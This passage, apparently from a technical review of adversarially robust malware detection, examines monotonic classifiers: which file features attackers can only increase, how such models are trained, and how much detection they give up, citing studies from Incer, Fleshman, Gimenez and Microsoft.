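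If the new features were monotonic under the attacker's transformations and $f \circ h$ were also monotonic, the score would never fall, by the proof of Proposition 1. This detector's score does fall, so no choice of $g$ and $h$ meets both conditions.

The formula in Proposition 2 still holds because the rest of the proof doesn't use the faulty step. The rest of the proof doesn't use robustness either, so the same construction works for any classifier, including one that an attacker can defeat by adding nine imports. Nothing guarantees that the attacker cannot lower the new features, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply to them, and we can't conclude anything about security from the split.

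Some classifiers let an input's score fall but still protect the verdict. Chen and colleagues train classifiers with the "high confidence property". If such a classifier is confident enough that an input is malicious, for instance at 0.98, no change to a chosen set of easily altered features can turn the verdict to benign, though the score may drop as far as the threshold. Chen and colleagues let these features influence borderline cases because they improve accuracy when nobody is attacking. The property is weaker than robustness as Gimenez and colleagues define it, because an input flagged with a confidence of 0.7 may still evade detection.

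Herzog and colleagues blur the distinction in their introduction, where they credit Gimenez and colleagues with showing that a score that never decreases is both sufficient and necessary for robustness to additive attacks. They draw it correctly later, where they write that robustness requires additions to preserve a malicious decision and call a score that cannot decrease a "stronger property".

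### The repair, and how little it gives

The proof works if it deals with the yes/no decision instead of the score. Let $d(P)$ be 1 if the detector flags $P$ and 0 if it doesn't. The definition of robustness then becomes

$$P \preceq_M P' \;\Longrightarrow\; d(P) \le d(P')$$

This rules out a drop from 1 to 0 and allows everything else. The scores 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, so the counterexample no longer applies. If $d$ is the only feature and the classifier outputs it unchanged, then the feature is monotonic under the attacker's transformations and the classifier is monotonic. Together with Proposition 1, this shows that a detector is robust if and only if its decision can be written as a monotonic classifier applied to monotonic features.

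Another repair keeps the score but requires the detector to be robust at every threshold, which is equivalent to requiring that no attack lowers the score. The detector whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 does not meet this requirement, because the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.7. The requirement matters because a vendor may raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. A detector with a monotonic score and monotonic features keeps its certificate after the change, although the certificate covers fewer files because the detector flags fewer, but a detector that is robust only at 0.5 may lose its certificate.

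The exact result is correct but gives almost no help in designing a detector. Its single feature is the detector's own classification, and anyone who can compute that already has a robust detector. The original proof has the same weakness, since $g$ can output the score. Proposition 2 doesn't identify any robust features or show that a learning algorithm could find them.

Proposition 2 does show that combining a post-processing step with a monotonic classifier excludes no robust decision rule. If a monotonic detector catches less malware than some other robust detector, the cause must be its features or its training. Gimenez and colleagues take this as a reason to learn the post-processing step and the classifier together. A useful post-processing step would do much less than decide whether a file is malware. For example, it could add the counts of CreateFile and CreateFileEx, giving a total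 that doesn't change when the attacker swaps one call for the other. ERDALT, the detector they built on this idea, looks for such combinations among weighted sums of the original features, but Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee that weighted sums are enough.

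## Which features can an attacker only increase?

The proof works only with monotonic features, which are features that no transformation in the threat model can lower. Whether a feature qualifies depends on both what it measures and how the detector computes it. For example, an attacker who can only add bytes to a file can lower a byte value's share of the file, but not the number of times it occurs. A feature that is monotonic when the attacker can only add content may also stop being monotonic when the attacker can replace or remove it.

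The table gives the direction in which each kind of change can move some common features. "Only up" includes staying the same.

| Feature | Adding content | Substituting or overwriting | Removing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence flag (the program imports CreateFile) | Only up | Can fall | Can fall |
| Count (number of imports) | Only up | Can fall | Can fall |
| Share or average (mean string length) | Either way | Either way | Either way |
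| Byte histogram, as shares | Either way | Either way | Either way |
| Byte histogram, as counts | Only up | Either way | Can fall |
| n-gram counts | Can fall if the addition splits a sequence | Either way | Either way |
| Mean entropy | Either way | Either way | Either way |
| Total entropy | Only up | Either way | Can fall |
| Free header field (build timestamp) | Unchanged | Either way | Can fall |
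| No signature from a trusted company | Only up | Only up | Only up |

Only the missing-signature flag is monotonic under all three kinds of change. A certificate that relies on any other feature holds only if the attacker can't make some of these changes.

### Flags and counts

If a feature records whether a program contains a particular item, adding other items cannot change it from present to absent. Herzog and colleagues call such features "set-shaped" because the extractor turns a program into an unordered set of strings, and additions don't remove any strings already in the set. All of Drebin's features are set-shaped. In Windows files, imports are set-shaped, but byte histograms and header values are not.

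Counts are also monotonic under addition, but they hold more information than flags, which can help an attacker who isn't limited to additions. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions of PDFRate, a detector of malicious PDF documents. Both versions used the same 135 features, which include the counts and positions of certain keywords. One version used the numbers themselves, and the other used only whether each number was zero. The attack, EvadeML, inserted, deleted and swapped parts of a document and checked in a sandbox that the result was still malicious. The version with numbers detected 2 of the 100 attacked documents, and the version with flags detected all 100. Without an attack, both had a ROC AUC above 99.9%. Neither classifier was monotonic, however, so the flags aren't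 guaranteed to withstand a different attack.

Feature hashing keeps counts monotonic as long as every name adds to its slot. A common variant subtracts 1 for about half of the names, so that collisions tend to cancel out. In that variant, adding an import can lower a slot's value.

### Shares and averages

Gimenez and colleagues call EMBER's histogram of string characters fragile because an attacker can hardly remove a program's readable strings but can easily dilute them. Suppose the strings contain 1,000 characters, and 200 of them are the letter *e*. If the attacker adds strings with 1,000 characters, none of them *e*, the letter's share falls from 20% to 10%, while its count stays at 200.

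An attacker can also lower an average by adding content. The EMBER file described earlier has 170 strings with a mean length of 8.17 characters. Adding 170 strings of five characters each would lower the mean to about 6.6, although the number of strings and their total length would both rise.

A designer can replace shares with counts, as *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did for byte histograms. But counts, unlike shares, grow with the size of the file. If a monotonic classifier that sees only byte counts flags a small malicious file, it must also flag every harmless file that has at least as many of each byte value, which includes many large ones.

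Whether an attacker can only increase n-gram counts depends on where they can add content. An insertion in the middle of a sequence breaks some n-grams, but data appended to the end of a file, or placed in a new section, leaves the existing ones intact. Byte n-gram counts are therefore monotonic against an attacker who can only append. API call n-gram counts are not, because an attacker can insert useless calls at many points in the sequence. Incer and colleagues dropped these n-grams because they couldn't make them monotonic.

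### Mean and total entropy

Entropy is usually a mean, in bits per byte. If the byte value $i$ occurs $n_i$ times in a section of $N$ bytes, the mean entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_i}{N}$$

Take a section of 1,000 bytes, split evenly between two values. Its mean entropy is 1 bit, and its total entropy, $N \times H$, is 1,000 bits. The attacker adds 1,000 bytes of one of the values, so the split is now 1,500 to 500:

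| | Bytes | Mean entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| After | 2,000 | 0.81 bits | about 1,623 bits |

The mean falls because the section has become more predictable. The total rises, and it can never fall when the attacker adds bytes. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$N H = N \log_2 N - \sum_i n_i \log_2 n_i$$

Adding a byte of value $j$ increases both $N$ and $n_j$ by 1. The function $x \log_2 x$ gets steeper as $x$ grows, and $N$ is at least as large as $n_j$, so the first term increases by at least as much as the sum.

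This holds only for added bytes. Overwriting varied bytes with a single value lowers the total entropy. Packing can lower it too, although people associate packing with high entropy. The .text section of the EMBER file has 3,584 bytes at 6.37 bits each, or about 22,800 bits. If a packer compressed it to 2,000 bytes, the total would be at most 16,000 bits, since a byte can hold at most 8 bits.

### Header fields and signatures

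An attacker can overwrite a header field such as the build timestamp with almost any value, because the program doesn't need it to run. Incer and colleagues therefore dropped header metadata. Abusnaina and colleagues include the number of sections among the easily changed header values, while Gimenez and colleagues chose it as a feature that is hard to reduce. They can both be right, because adding a section is much easier than removing one that the program uses.

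An attacker can turn a "has a signature" flag on or off, because signatures can be stripped and anyone can create a key and sign a file with it. Incer and colleagues instead gave each trusted signer a flag that is 1 if the program lacks that signer's signature. An attacker can strip a Microsoft signature, which raises the flag, but presumably can't obtain one to lower it. They chose signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training set, then checked the list by hand. An attacker who steals a trusted company's signing key could still lower the flag.

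A flag for a genuine signature from a trusted company lets a monotonic classifier use evidence that a program is harmless. The signature can safely lower the score because attackers can't add one the way they can add harmless-looking imports.

### Forty features for an attacker without source code

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs by hand, compared with more than 2,000 in EMBER. Their paper describes them by example:

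- Signs of tampering, such as a removed signature or a modified DOS stub (a small program, left over from the days of MS-DOS, at the start of every Windows executable).
- Measures of the file's sections: how many there are, and how much total entropy a section has.
- Measures of the import table: how many functions the program imports statically, and how many keywords appear in their names.

A keyword count can also withstand some substitutions. If "File" is one of the keywords, swapping CreateFile for CreateFileEx doesn't change the count, because both names contain "File".

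Gimenez and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, and on that basis they consider the features monotonic. A monotonic classifier that uses these features therefore has a robustness certificate. The certificate covers a criminal who rents malware and alters the finished file, but not the malware's developer, who can restructure the program and recompile it.

Some of the features look less safe than others, even against an attacker without the source code. Incer and colleagues think an attacker can easily swap a static import for the identical dynamic one, which the program looks up while it runs. The swap would lower the number of static imports and possibly the keyword count. Gimenez and colleagues, however, hold that removing a static import requires the source code. If Incer and colleagues are right, these features aren't monotonic for the attacker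 that Gimenez and colleagues have in mind. The success of the 40 features against eight particular attacks doesn't settle which group is right.

Whether an attacker can only increase the other features depends on details of the extractor. Tampering with a normal DOS stub sets the flag for a modified stub, but an attacker could also clear the flag by replacing an unusual stub with a normal one. If the detector finds a section by its name, the attacker can rename the section, and the entropy recorded under the old name drops to zero. Summing the entropy of all sections would avoid this.

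### Half of 200,000 features

Incer and colleagues started from about 200,000 yes/no features, in 13 categories, that Miller and colleagues had extracted from VirusTotal reports. Some features came from the file itself and others from running it in a sandbox. Incer and colleagues went through the categories and asked whether an attacker could change the features easily and without risk of breaking the malware. They removed features that the attacker could switch both on and off, but a feature could stay if the attacker could switch it in only one direction or not at all.

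Incer and colleagues kept all or part of eight feature categories, with about 100,000 features in total. These include file operations, changes to the Windows registry, and the processes that a program creates, injects code into or terminates. They dropped the IP addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can use a proxy or move to another server. They also dropped the names of mutexes, which are locks that some malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice, because an attacker can rename them.

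Several categories became monotonic only after Incer and colleagues redefined the features:

| Original feature | Why it was unsuitable | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flags for static and dynamic imports | The attacker can swap one for the other | One flag for either |
| One flag for each packer | The attacker can switch to another packer | One flag for any packer |
| One flag for each signer | Anyone can create a key and sign | "Not signed by this trusted company" |
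| Number of files opened, written and so on | The other features are yes/no | Flags for at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on |

The flags in the last row work because they are thresholds. A program that writes three files has the flags for "at least 1" and "at least 2", and writing two more files adds "at least 4" without switching anything off. If the flags were for ranges, writing two more files would switch off the flag for "2 to 4". Incer and colleagues define the flags as thresholds in their text, but their list of important features includes names that look like ranges, such as FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4. If the code did use ranges, these features broke the guarantee.

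Incer and colleagues' reasons for calling features monotonic also vary in strength. The single packer flag was the second most used feature in their decision trees, after a reputation score from the security company Symantec. They treat the flag as monotonic because an attacker who packs malware presumably has a reason to, such as hiding it from other antivirus products. This relies on a judgement about the attacker's motives, since someone who still has the unpacked file can distribute that instead, though the other products may then catch it.

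Judging whole categories of features also misses differences between programs. Removing an import that the malware uses is difficult, but a program may import functions or read files that it doesn't need, and an attacker can remove those imports and reads with less risk. The proof requires that the attacker can't lower any feature in any program, while Incer and colleagues argue about what is typical. They acknowledge that a determined attacker can find other ways to do the same job and say only that this "might not be trivial".

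### Features that malware needs

Tong and colleagues use a stricter criterion, calling a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it by itself without breaking the malicious function. Some of their PDF detectors use structural paths, which describe how to reach an object from the root of the document. The path to an object that contains the malicious code is likely to be conserved, while a generic path such as /Type is not. Each path has a flag that records whether it is present, so an attacker who can only add content cannot switch off either flag. The difference matters with EvadeML, which can also delete and swap objects.

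A feature can predict malware well without being conserved. Tong and colleagues tried to find conserved features with sparse regularisation, a training method that sets most weights to zero and keeps the features that best separate the two classes. The method failed to recover them and didn't produce robust detectors. Some features predict malware well only because attackers don't bother to change them. Many attackers leave a document's author blank, for example, but could easily fill it in. If the feature is "has an author", a monotonic classifier avoids this problem because a missing author can't raise its malware score.

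Tong and colleagues use conserved features to improve adversarial training and don't claim to prove robustness. They first trained two structure-based detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, against simulated attacks that could change any feature. The detectors then withstood EvadeML on 62% and 70% of the test documents, compared with 96% and 98% after training against EvadeML itself. The simulated attacks had changed features that a real attacker must leave unchanged, so some of the training examples wouldn't have worked as malware. When Tong and colleagues kept the conserved features fixed in the simulations, the training became effective for these detectors too.

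The words "by itself" in the definition allow for substitution, since an attacker may be able to remove one path if they add an equivalent one. Hidost merges equivalent paths, much as Incer and colleagues merged static and dynamic imports. It has 961 features, compared with 6,087 in the older SL2013. However, before any adversarial training, Hidost withstood EvadeML on only 2% of the documents, while SL2013 withstood it on 16%. Merging equivalents removes one way to lower a feature, but it doesn't protect a classifier whose malware score falls when an attacker adds harmless-looking content.

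A detector can also miss a conserved feature that is still in the file. The PDF standard allows more than one spelling of the same keyword, and the version of PDFRate that Tong and colleagues tested recognised only the usual one. Their attack respelled keywords the malware needed, which reduced the corresponding features to zero while the documents still worked. To prevent this, an extractor has to interpret a file the same way as the program that opens it.

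### Testing whether the features really rise

Abusnaina and colleagues set out guidelines for robust features of Windows programs and accept three kinds:

- Features that the attacker can't set freely, directly or by changing something else, such as information about the software's certificate.
- Features that additions can only raise, such as counts of byte values, imports, exports and strings.
- Features computed separately for each section, with a fixed place in the vector that no other section shares.

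The last kind allows some features that are fragile when computed for the whole file. If a new section has its own place in the feature vector, adding it cannot change the byte shares or mean entropy recorded for the .text section, but appending bytes to .text itself still can.

They also tested a monotonic model on a subset of EMBER's features that excluded those that can fall when content is added, such as entropy. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 33.7% of 3,000 malicious files from 2020. Appending data from harmless programs to the files did not change the detection rate. Stripping header and debugging information lowered it to 29.0%, which is consistent with the table above, because stripping removes bytes and lowers their counts. Inserting sections from harmless programs lowered it to 17.8%, although this attack was meant only to add content.

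A monotonic classifier can stop detecting a file only if the value of some feature falls. Either inserting the sections lowered features that Abusnaina and colleagues had classed as monotonic, or the classifier wasn't monotonic. Their results don't fit well with their suggestion that the new sections overwrote unused bytes between the old ones. When they set those bytes to a fixed value before extracting the features, detection still fell from 33.5% to 19.0%. When they instead removed the data after the last section, it fell only from 28.5% to 27.1%. The tool that inserted the sections may have changed something at the end of the file, but they didn't test this.

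A designer could catch such errors without a classifier by comparing each feature's value before and after each transformation on many files. Any decrease shows that the feature isn't monotonic, but finding none doesn't prove that it is.

### How a feature list goes out of date

According to Gimenez and colleagues, choosing the 40 features required a risk analysis and a good knowledge of what attackers can do, and repeating the process in another field would require an expert. The expert has to know the file format, the tools attackers use, how much effort those tools take, and how the extractor handles unusual files. Selecting features automatically from examples of attacks avoids much of this work, but the result depends on which attacks the examples include.

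Features can lose their value for detection as software changes. Some of the most informative features in Incer and colleagues' data, collected between 2011 and 2014, were file paths under "Documents and Settings", the folder where Windows XP kept users' files but later versions don't. On Android, Herzog and colleagues found that 85% of the distinct strings in their test period never occurred in the training year, but this figure overstates the problem for a detector that uses a selected list of features. Their list of 10,000 strings covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% afterwards. Coverage presumably fell so little because many of the new strings are names and addresses that occur in very few apps.

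A feature can also stop being monotonic, for instance when someone releases a tool that removes imports from finished programs. The certificate is void from the day an attacker can use the tool, but the detector still scores ordinary malware exactly as before. This makes the change harder to notice than features losing their value, which lowers the detection rate, after which the vendor can retrain.

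Incer and colleagues argue that retraining makes the monotonicity assumption more accurate over time. Attackers trying to evade the detector will remove whatever their malware can do without, so a detector retrained on the stripped versions will rely on features that are harder to remove. The argument is plausible for unused imports and unnecessary file accesses, but it doesn't cover a new tool that lets attackers replace something the malware needs. When such a tool appears, the expert has to revise the threat model and check the features again.

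## How are monotonic detectors built, and how much detection do they lose?

A designer who has a list of features that attackers can only raise still needs a classifier whose malware score never falls when one of them rises. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a classifier, because it lowers the score for features that are more common in harmless files. Designers therefore modify the training in ways that depend on the type of classifier.

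### Logistic regression without negative weights

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a bias, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\mathsf{T}x + b)}}$$

The squeezing function, called a sigmoid, always rises with its input, so if no weight is negative, increasing a feature never lowers the score. The bias can have any value because it is the same for every file.

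Training changes the weights in many small steps, each slightly reducing the errors on the training files. Fleshman and colleagues add one operation, which sets every negative weight to zero after each step. Suppose an import common in harmless software has a weight of 0.03, and the next step lowers it by 0.05. The weight becomes −0.02 and is then reset to 0. It stays at 0 as long as further training steps would lower it. Anyone can check the finished model for negative weights.

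### Decision trees with bounds

Decision trees have no such weights. Incer and colleagues used XGBoost, a software library that builds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The score is the sum of the trees' values, so making each tree monotonic makes the score monotonic.

XGBoost grows a tree by splitting the training files into two groups according to one feature, and then splitting each group again. If the group with the higher feature value would get the lower score, XGBoost rejects the split. This check alone isn't enough. In an invented tree, the first split gives unpacked programs a value of −0.4 and packed programs a value of 0.6. The next splits divide both groups by the number of files a program writes:

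| | Writes fewer than 8 files | Writes 8 or more files |
|---|---|---|
| Not packed | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Packed | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Every split passes the check, because packed programs as a group score higher than unpacked ones and the score rises with the number of files written in both rows. But the developer of an unpacked program that writes ten files can lower its score from 0.8 to 0.7 by packing it.

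XGBoost prevents this by setting a bound of 0.1 at the first split, halfway between −0.4 and 0.6. No later split can give unpacked programs more than 0.1 or packed programs less. The 0.8 in the table becomes 0.1, so packing now raises the value from 0.1 to 0.7. Each further split adds its own bound and passes the earlier bounds down to the groups below it.

The bounds are stricter than they need to be. The tree would also have been monotonic with 0.65 in place of 0.8, but XGBoost sets the bound before it makes the later splits. Later trees can make up for some of the difference.

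### Networks of non-decreasing layers

A neural network sends the features through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights $W$, adds biases $b$, and applies an activation function $\phi$ to every result:

$$h = \phi(Wx + b)$$

If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any entry of $Wx + b$. If $\phi$ also never decreases as its input rises, raising an input cannot lower any output of the layer. Common activation functions meet this condition, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and tanh, which maps numbers to values between −1 and 1.

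*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) explains why the property carries over from the layers to the whole network. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be two such layers. Then

$$x \le x' \;\Longrightarrow\; F_1(x) \le F_1(x') \;\Longrightarrow\; F_2(F_1(x)) \le F_2(F_1(x'))$$

The first layer's outputs are the second layer's inputs. Since none of them has fallen, the second layer's outputs cannot fall either, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

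Every layer has to meet the non-negative weight condition. Suppose a hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(2 - x)$ and the output layer multiplies the result by 1. The output layer has no negative weight, but raising $x$ from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 2 to 0. Fleshman and colleagues write that it is enough to constrain the final layer and keep its inputs non-negative, which would permit this network, but their code constrains every layer. Kargarnovin and colleagues found that constraining only one of their network's two parts did not make the network fully robust.

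Min-max networks are another design. They compute many weighted sums without negative weights, arrange these in groups, take the smallest sum in each group, and then take the largest of those. The smallest and the largest of a set of numbers cannot fall when the numbers rise, so the result is monotonic. The minimum works like "and" and the maximum like "or". For example, a rule that flags programs with at least 10 sections and at least 10 suspicious imports needs only one minimum:

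$$\min(\text{sections}, \text{imports}) \ge 10$$

A ReLU network with no negative weights cannot reproduce this rule exactly. Its score before the final sigmoid is a convex function, so the score halfway between two programs is never higher than the average of their scores. The rule passes a program with 18 sections and 2 suspicious imports, and one with 2 sections and 18 suspicious imports. If the network scores both below the threshold, it must also score a program with 10 sections and 10 suspicious imports below the threshold, but the rule flags that program.

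### Averages and lookup tables

A network with non-decreasing layers can still lose the guarantee in the steps between them. Many detectors handle a varying number of items, such as the functions in a program, by computing a list of numbers for each item and then pooling the lists into one. If they pool by taking the average or the minimum, an attacker can lower the result by adding items with low values. For this reason, *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov and colleagues at the security company Kaspersky, 2018) replaces a mixture of minimum, maximum and average with the maximum alone.

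Mal2GCN represents a program as a graph of functions that call each other, counts the API calls and text strings in each function, and averages the results across functions. Kargarnovin and colleagues claim a guarantee against code inserted inside the malware's functions, which can only raise those counts. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds many nearly empty functions, which could lower the average.

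MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, has a different problem. It represents each byte value as eight learned numbers, and it fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol that has its own eight numbers. Fleshman and colleagues gave MalConv non-negative weights and appended content to 1,000 malicious files. They expected none to evade detection, but 0.6% did. In training, the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware, probably because malicious files were shorter on average. The appended content replaced some of the padding and removed that evidence, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

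Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding symbol's numbers at zero. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite later studies that evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content, and they blame the lookup table itself. Byte values are labels rather than quantities, so replacing one value with another need not raise the numbers the table assigns.

### The evidence a monotonic classifier gives up

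*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) describes a kind of rule that a monotonic classifier cannot contain, even when the rule is accurate for unmanipulated files. Such a rule labels a program as malware if it has features A and B and lacks feature C, so an attacker can evade it by adding C.

Suppose 100 programs in a test set have both A and B and differ only in C. Sixty are malicious and lack C, and the other 40 are harmless and have it. An ordinary classifier can use C to separate the two groups perfectly. A monotonic classifier must score the harmless programs at least as high as the malicious ones, because they have all the same features plus C. It can flag all 100 and raise 40 false alarms, or flag none and miss 60 malicious programs. A vendor who tolerates few false alarms has to choose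 the second option.

The loss in detection therefore depends on how often malware differs from harmless software only by lacking something that harmless software has. If the features include enough direct signs of malicious behaviour, the classifier can detect malware without evidence of harmlessness.

### What early detectors lost

The first measurements date from 2018. Incer and colleagues had 5.7 million VirusTotal scans of 1.1 million programs, made between 2011 and 2014. They chose five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date, and tested on the 40,000 scans that came next. Fleshman and colleagues trained on two million files and compared MalConv with a logistic regression model that records which byte 6-grams a file contains. Kouzemtchenko trained a network with two hidden layers on the Drebin features. The table gives the share of malware that these detectors and the later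 Mal2GCN caught when nobody was attacking them:

| Detector | Unconstrained | Monotonic or non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on VirusTotal reports | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Logistic regression on byte 6-grams | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Network on Drebin features | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Mal2GCN | 97.2% | 95.1% |

Incer and colleagues trained both versions in the first row to a target false positive rate of 1%, and they call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It varied between 8 and 20 points over the five dates. But their ordinary classifier used all 200,000 features, while the monotonic one used only the half they considered safe. They didn't test an ordinary classifier on the reduced features, so the 13 points reflect both the dropped features and the monotonic constraint. Herzog and colleagues have since re-tested trees of this kind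 on Android.

Detection rates fell quickly for both of Incer and colleagues' classifiers. The monotonic classifier trained in February 2014 detected 56.7% of the malware that came next, but only 32.7% of the malware from June. The ordinary classifier's rate fell from 69.3% to 44.8%. A certificate applies only to malware the classifier detects, so after four months without retraining it would have covered about a third of the new malware.

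Fleshman and colleagues argue that their loss suits security companies because it consists mostly of missed malware, which these companies prefer to false alarms. But the constraint did not reduce false alarms, which weakens the argument. The paper's published precision and recall imply that, for every 1,000 malicious files in the test, the constraint raised the 6-gram model's missed files from 13 to 115 and its false alarms from about 79 to about 82. The constraint did make the model immune to an attack that appends harmless-looking 6-grams to malicious files. Without it, appending the 41 most harmless-looking 6-grams let every file evade detection. For MalConv, 95.4% of the attacked files evaded detection without the constraint.

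They also tested spam filters that record which of 10,000 common words a message contains. Adding seven words to each spam message was enough to defeat the ordinary filter on a collection of emails from 2006, and four words were enough on one from 2007. The constraint stopped the attack on both. It lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 82.6% on the older collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the newer one, so the same method can lose more than twice as much accuracy on one dataset as on another.

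Forbidding negative weights raised the false positive rate in Kouzemtchenko's tests from 0.21% to 0.75%, or from 21 to 75 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless apps. It also cut the success rate from 96.7% to zero for an attack that adds entries to an app's manifest. He then tried to recover the lost accuracy by penalising negative weights during training instead of forbidding them, but the best network trained this way did worse than the strictly constrained one on every measure.

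Kouzemtchenko also compared the constraint with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probability scores. Under the same attack, only 3% to 7% of the malware evaded the distilled networks. But when he tested a distilled network on altered apps that had evaded the ordinary one, 95.3% of them evaded it too. Distillation had only hidden from the attacker which changes would work, whereas a monotonic network has no such changes.

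The monotonicity constraint lowered Mal2GCN's detection rate by only two points and slightly reduced its false alarms. On the same files, it lowered MalConv's detection rate by almost nine points. The features probably contribute to this difference, because the API calls and strings Mal2GCN uses give a classifier more direct evidence of what a program does than the raw bytes MalConv reads.

### A score after every line of the log

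Kaspersky's model reads the log of a running program and has to decide, after each new line, whether to stop it. The researchers collected about four million logs from the company's sandbox, and used 2.9 million for training and 1.2 million for testing. They made the weights non-negative by replacing each with its absolute value. The ROC AUC of the different versions was:

| Classifier | Complete log | After every line |
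|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotonic linear model | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotonic network with four hidden layers | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Min-max network | 0.994 | 0.994 |

The right-hand column uses the highest score each program reached at any point, because a real product would have stopped the program there. A monotonic score is highest at the end of the log, so both columns agree. The unconstrained network's score rises and falls while a program runs, so many harmless programs briefly looked malicious, and the network did hardly better than guessing by this measure.

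The figure of 0.511 comes from a random sample of 1,000 logs, because scoring every line takes a long time. The unconstrained network was trained only on complete logs. The result shows that such a network cannot simply be run line by line, but one designed for unfinished logs might do better. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* notes that training one is difficult, because a malicious program may behave harmlessly for a long time and nobody knows at which line its log should start to count as malicious.

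On complete logs, the constraint lowers AUC by less than one point in the best version, but it greatly increases the number of ranking errors. The min-max network ranks a harmless program above a malicious one in about 0.6% of pairs, about 3,000 times as often as the unconstrained network (0.0002%). The researchers give no detection rates at a low false positive rate, so the practical loss is unknown.

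In exchange, the monotonic score can flag malware while it is still running, as one of their examples shows. A ransomware program went through the disk, changing and renaming files one after another. Its score rose as it worked and crossed the threshold after about 350 events, so stopping the program then would have saved the files it had not yet reached.

### Two classifiers side by side

Incer and colleagues also combined their monotonic classifier with an ordinary one and flagged every file that either classifier flagged. Files that the monotonic classifier detects stay detected under any attack in the threat model, even if the ordinary classifier misses them. False alarms from both classifiers count toward the same limit, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

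In one combination, the monotonic classifier detected 56% of the malware and the ordinary one 69%. Together they detected 73% with 1.1% false positives, about as much as the ordinary classifier detected alone with 0.9%. When nobody attacks, the combination therefore recovers nearly all of the detection that the monotonic classifier loses. The guarantee covers only the 56%, however, and an attacker might still evade detection with the other 17%.

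Fleshman and colleagues instead propose using the unconstrained model normally and switching to the constrained one when something suggests an attack. The guarantee then holds only if the defender notices the attack, whereas Incer and colleagues' combination needs no such signal.

Microsoft adopted Incer and colleagues' idea and deployed its first monotonic logistic regression models in late 2018 in the cloud service that supports its Defender antivirus. The company says these models detect less malware overall than its unconstrained models, and it runs them alongside those models. It later had three monotonic models in use. Each month, one of them blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices where no other model blocked it. Microsoft does not report the models' detection or false positive rates.

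Microsoft's main example is signed malware. Some criminals impersonate legitimate businesses to obtain code-signing certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware of early 2019 carried a valid signature. An ordinary classifier may count the signature as evidence that the file is harmless. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures, while Incer and colleagues counted signatures from a few trusted companies in a file's favor.

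Microsoft combines the models' verdicts with a stacked ensemble, another classifier that takes their results as inputs. Microsoft's *Inside out*, an overview of Defender's components, describes the same arrangement, and later Microsoft product documentation, which mentions a 2023 evaluation, still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models". A stacked ensemble doesn't automatically keep the monotonic models' guarantee. When an attacker adds harmless-looking content, the monotonic models' scores can't fall, but the unconstrained models' scores may, and the ensemble could let the file through. Microsoft doesn't say how the ensemble weighs the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the final verdict is protected.

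### Forty features and two thousand

Gimenez and colleagues separated the effect of the features from that of the constraint by training the same types of classifier on their 40 hand-picked features and on the EMBER features. They needed working programs because the attacks alter real files, but public collections such as EMBER contain only features. They therefore used 67,000 malicious files from an earlier study, 100 from each of 670 malware families, and 16,611 harmless programs from Windows installations and online software repositories.

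They trained on 120 of the families and tested on the other 550, so the AUC measures how well a detector recognises families it has never met. The robustness figures come from the test described earlier, with eight attacks on 200 detected files per classifier. The attacks belong to a public toolkit, preserve a program's function and use only the detector's output. None of the detectors had any other protection:

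| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0% |

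The method in the last row classifies a file by the training files most similar to it. All 200 files tested against it evaded detection with the EMBER features, but only 13 did with the 40 features. Careful feature selection accounts for nearly all the empirical robustness of the classifiers with the 40 features. The ordinary network withstood all the attacks without any constraint.

With the 40 features, the constraint lowered the network's AUC by 21 points and the trees' by 16. Gimenez and colleagues don't analyse why, but the reason may be that many of the features are totals, such as the number of sections, the number of imports and the total entropy, which are high in any large program. A monotonic classifier can't learn, as an ordinary one can, that a file with very few listed imports is suspicious, perhaps because it is packed. It must give a large office program at least as high a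 score as a small malicious file with lower totals. An attacker can't easily lower a feature if the malware needs what it counts, but harmless programs need such things too.

The network may have lost more detection than the trees because of its design. Gimenez and colleagues took the design from an earlier paper on convex networks, and a convex score cannot represent rules such as "many sections and many suspicious imports", which trees can.

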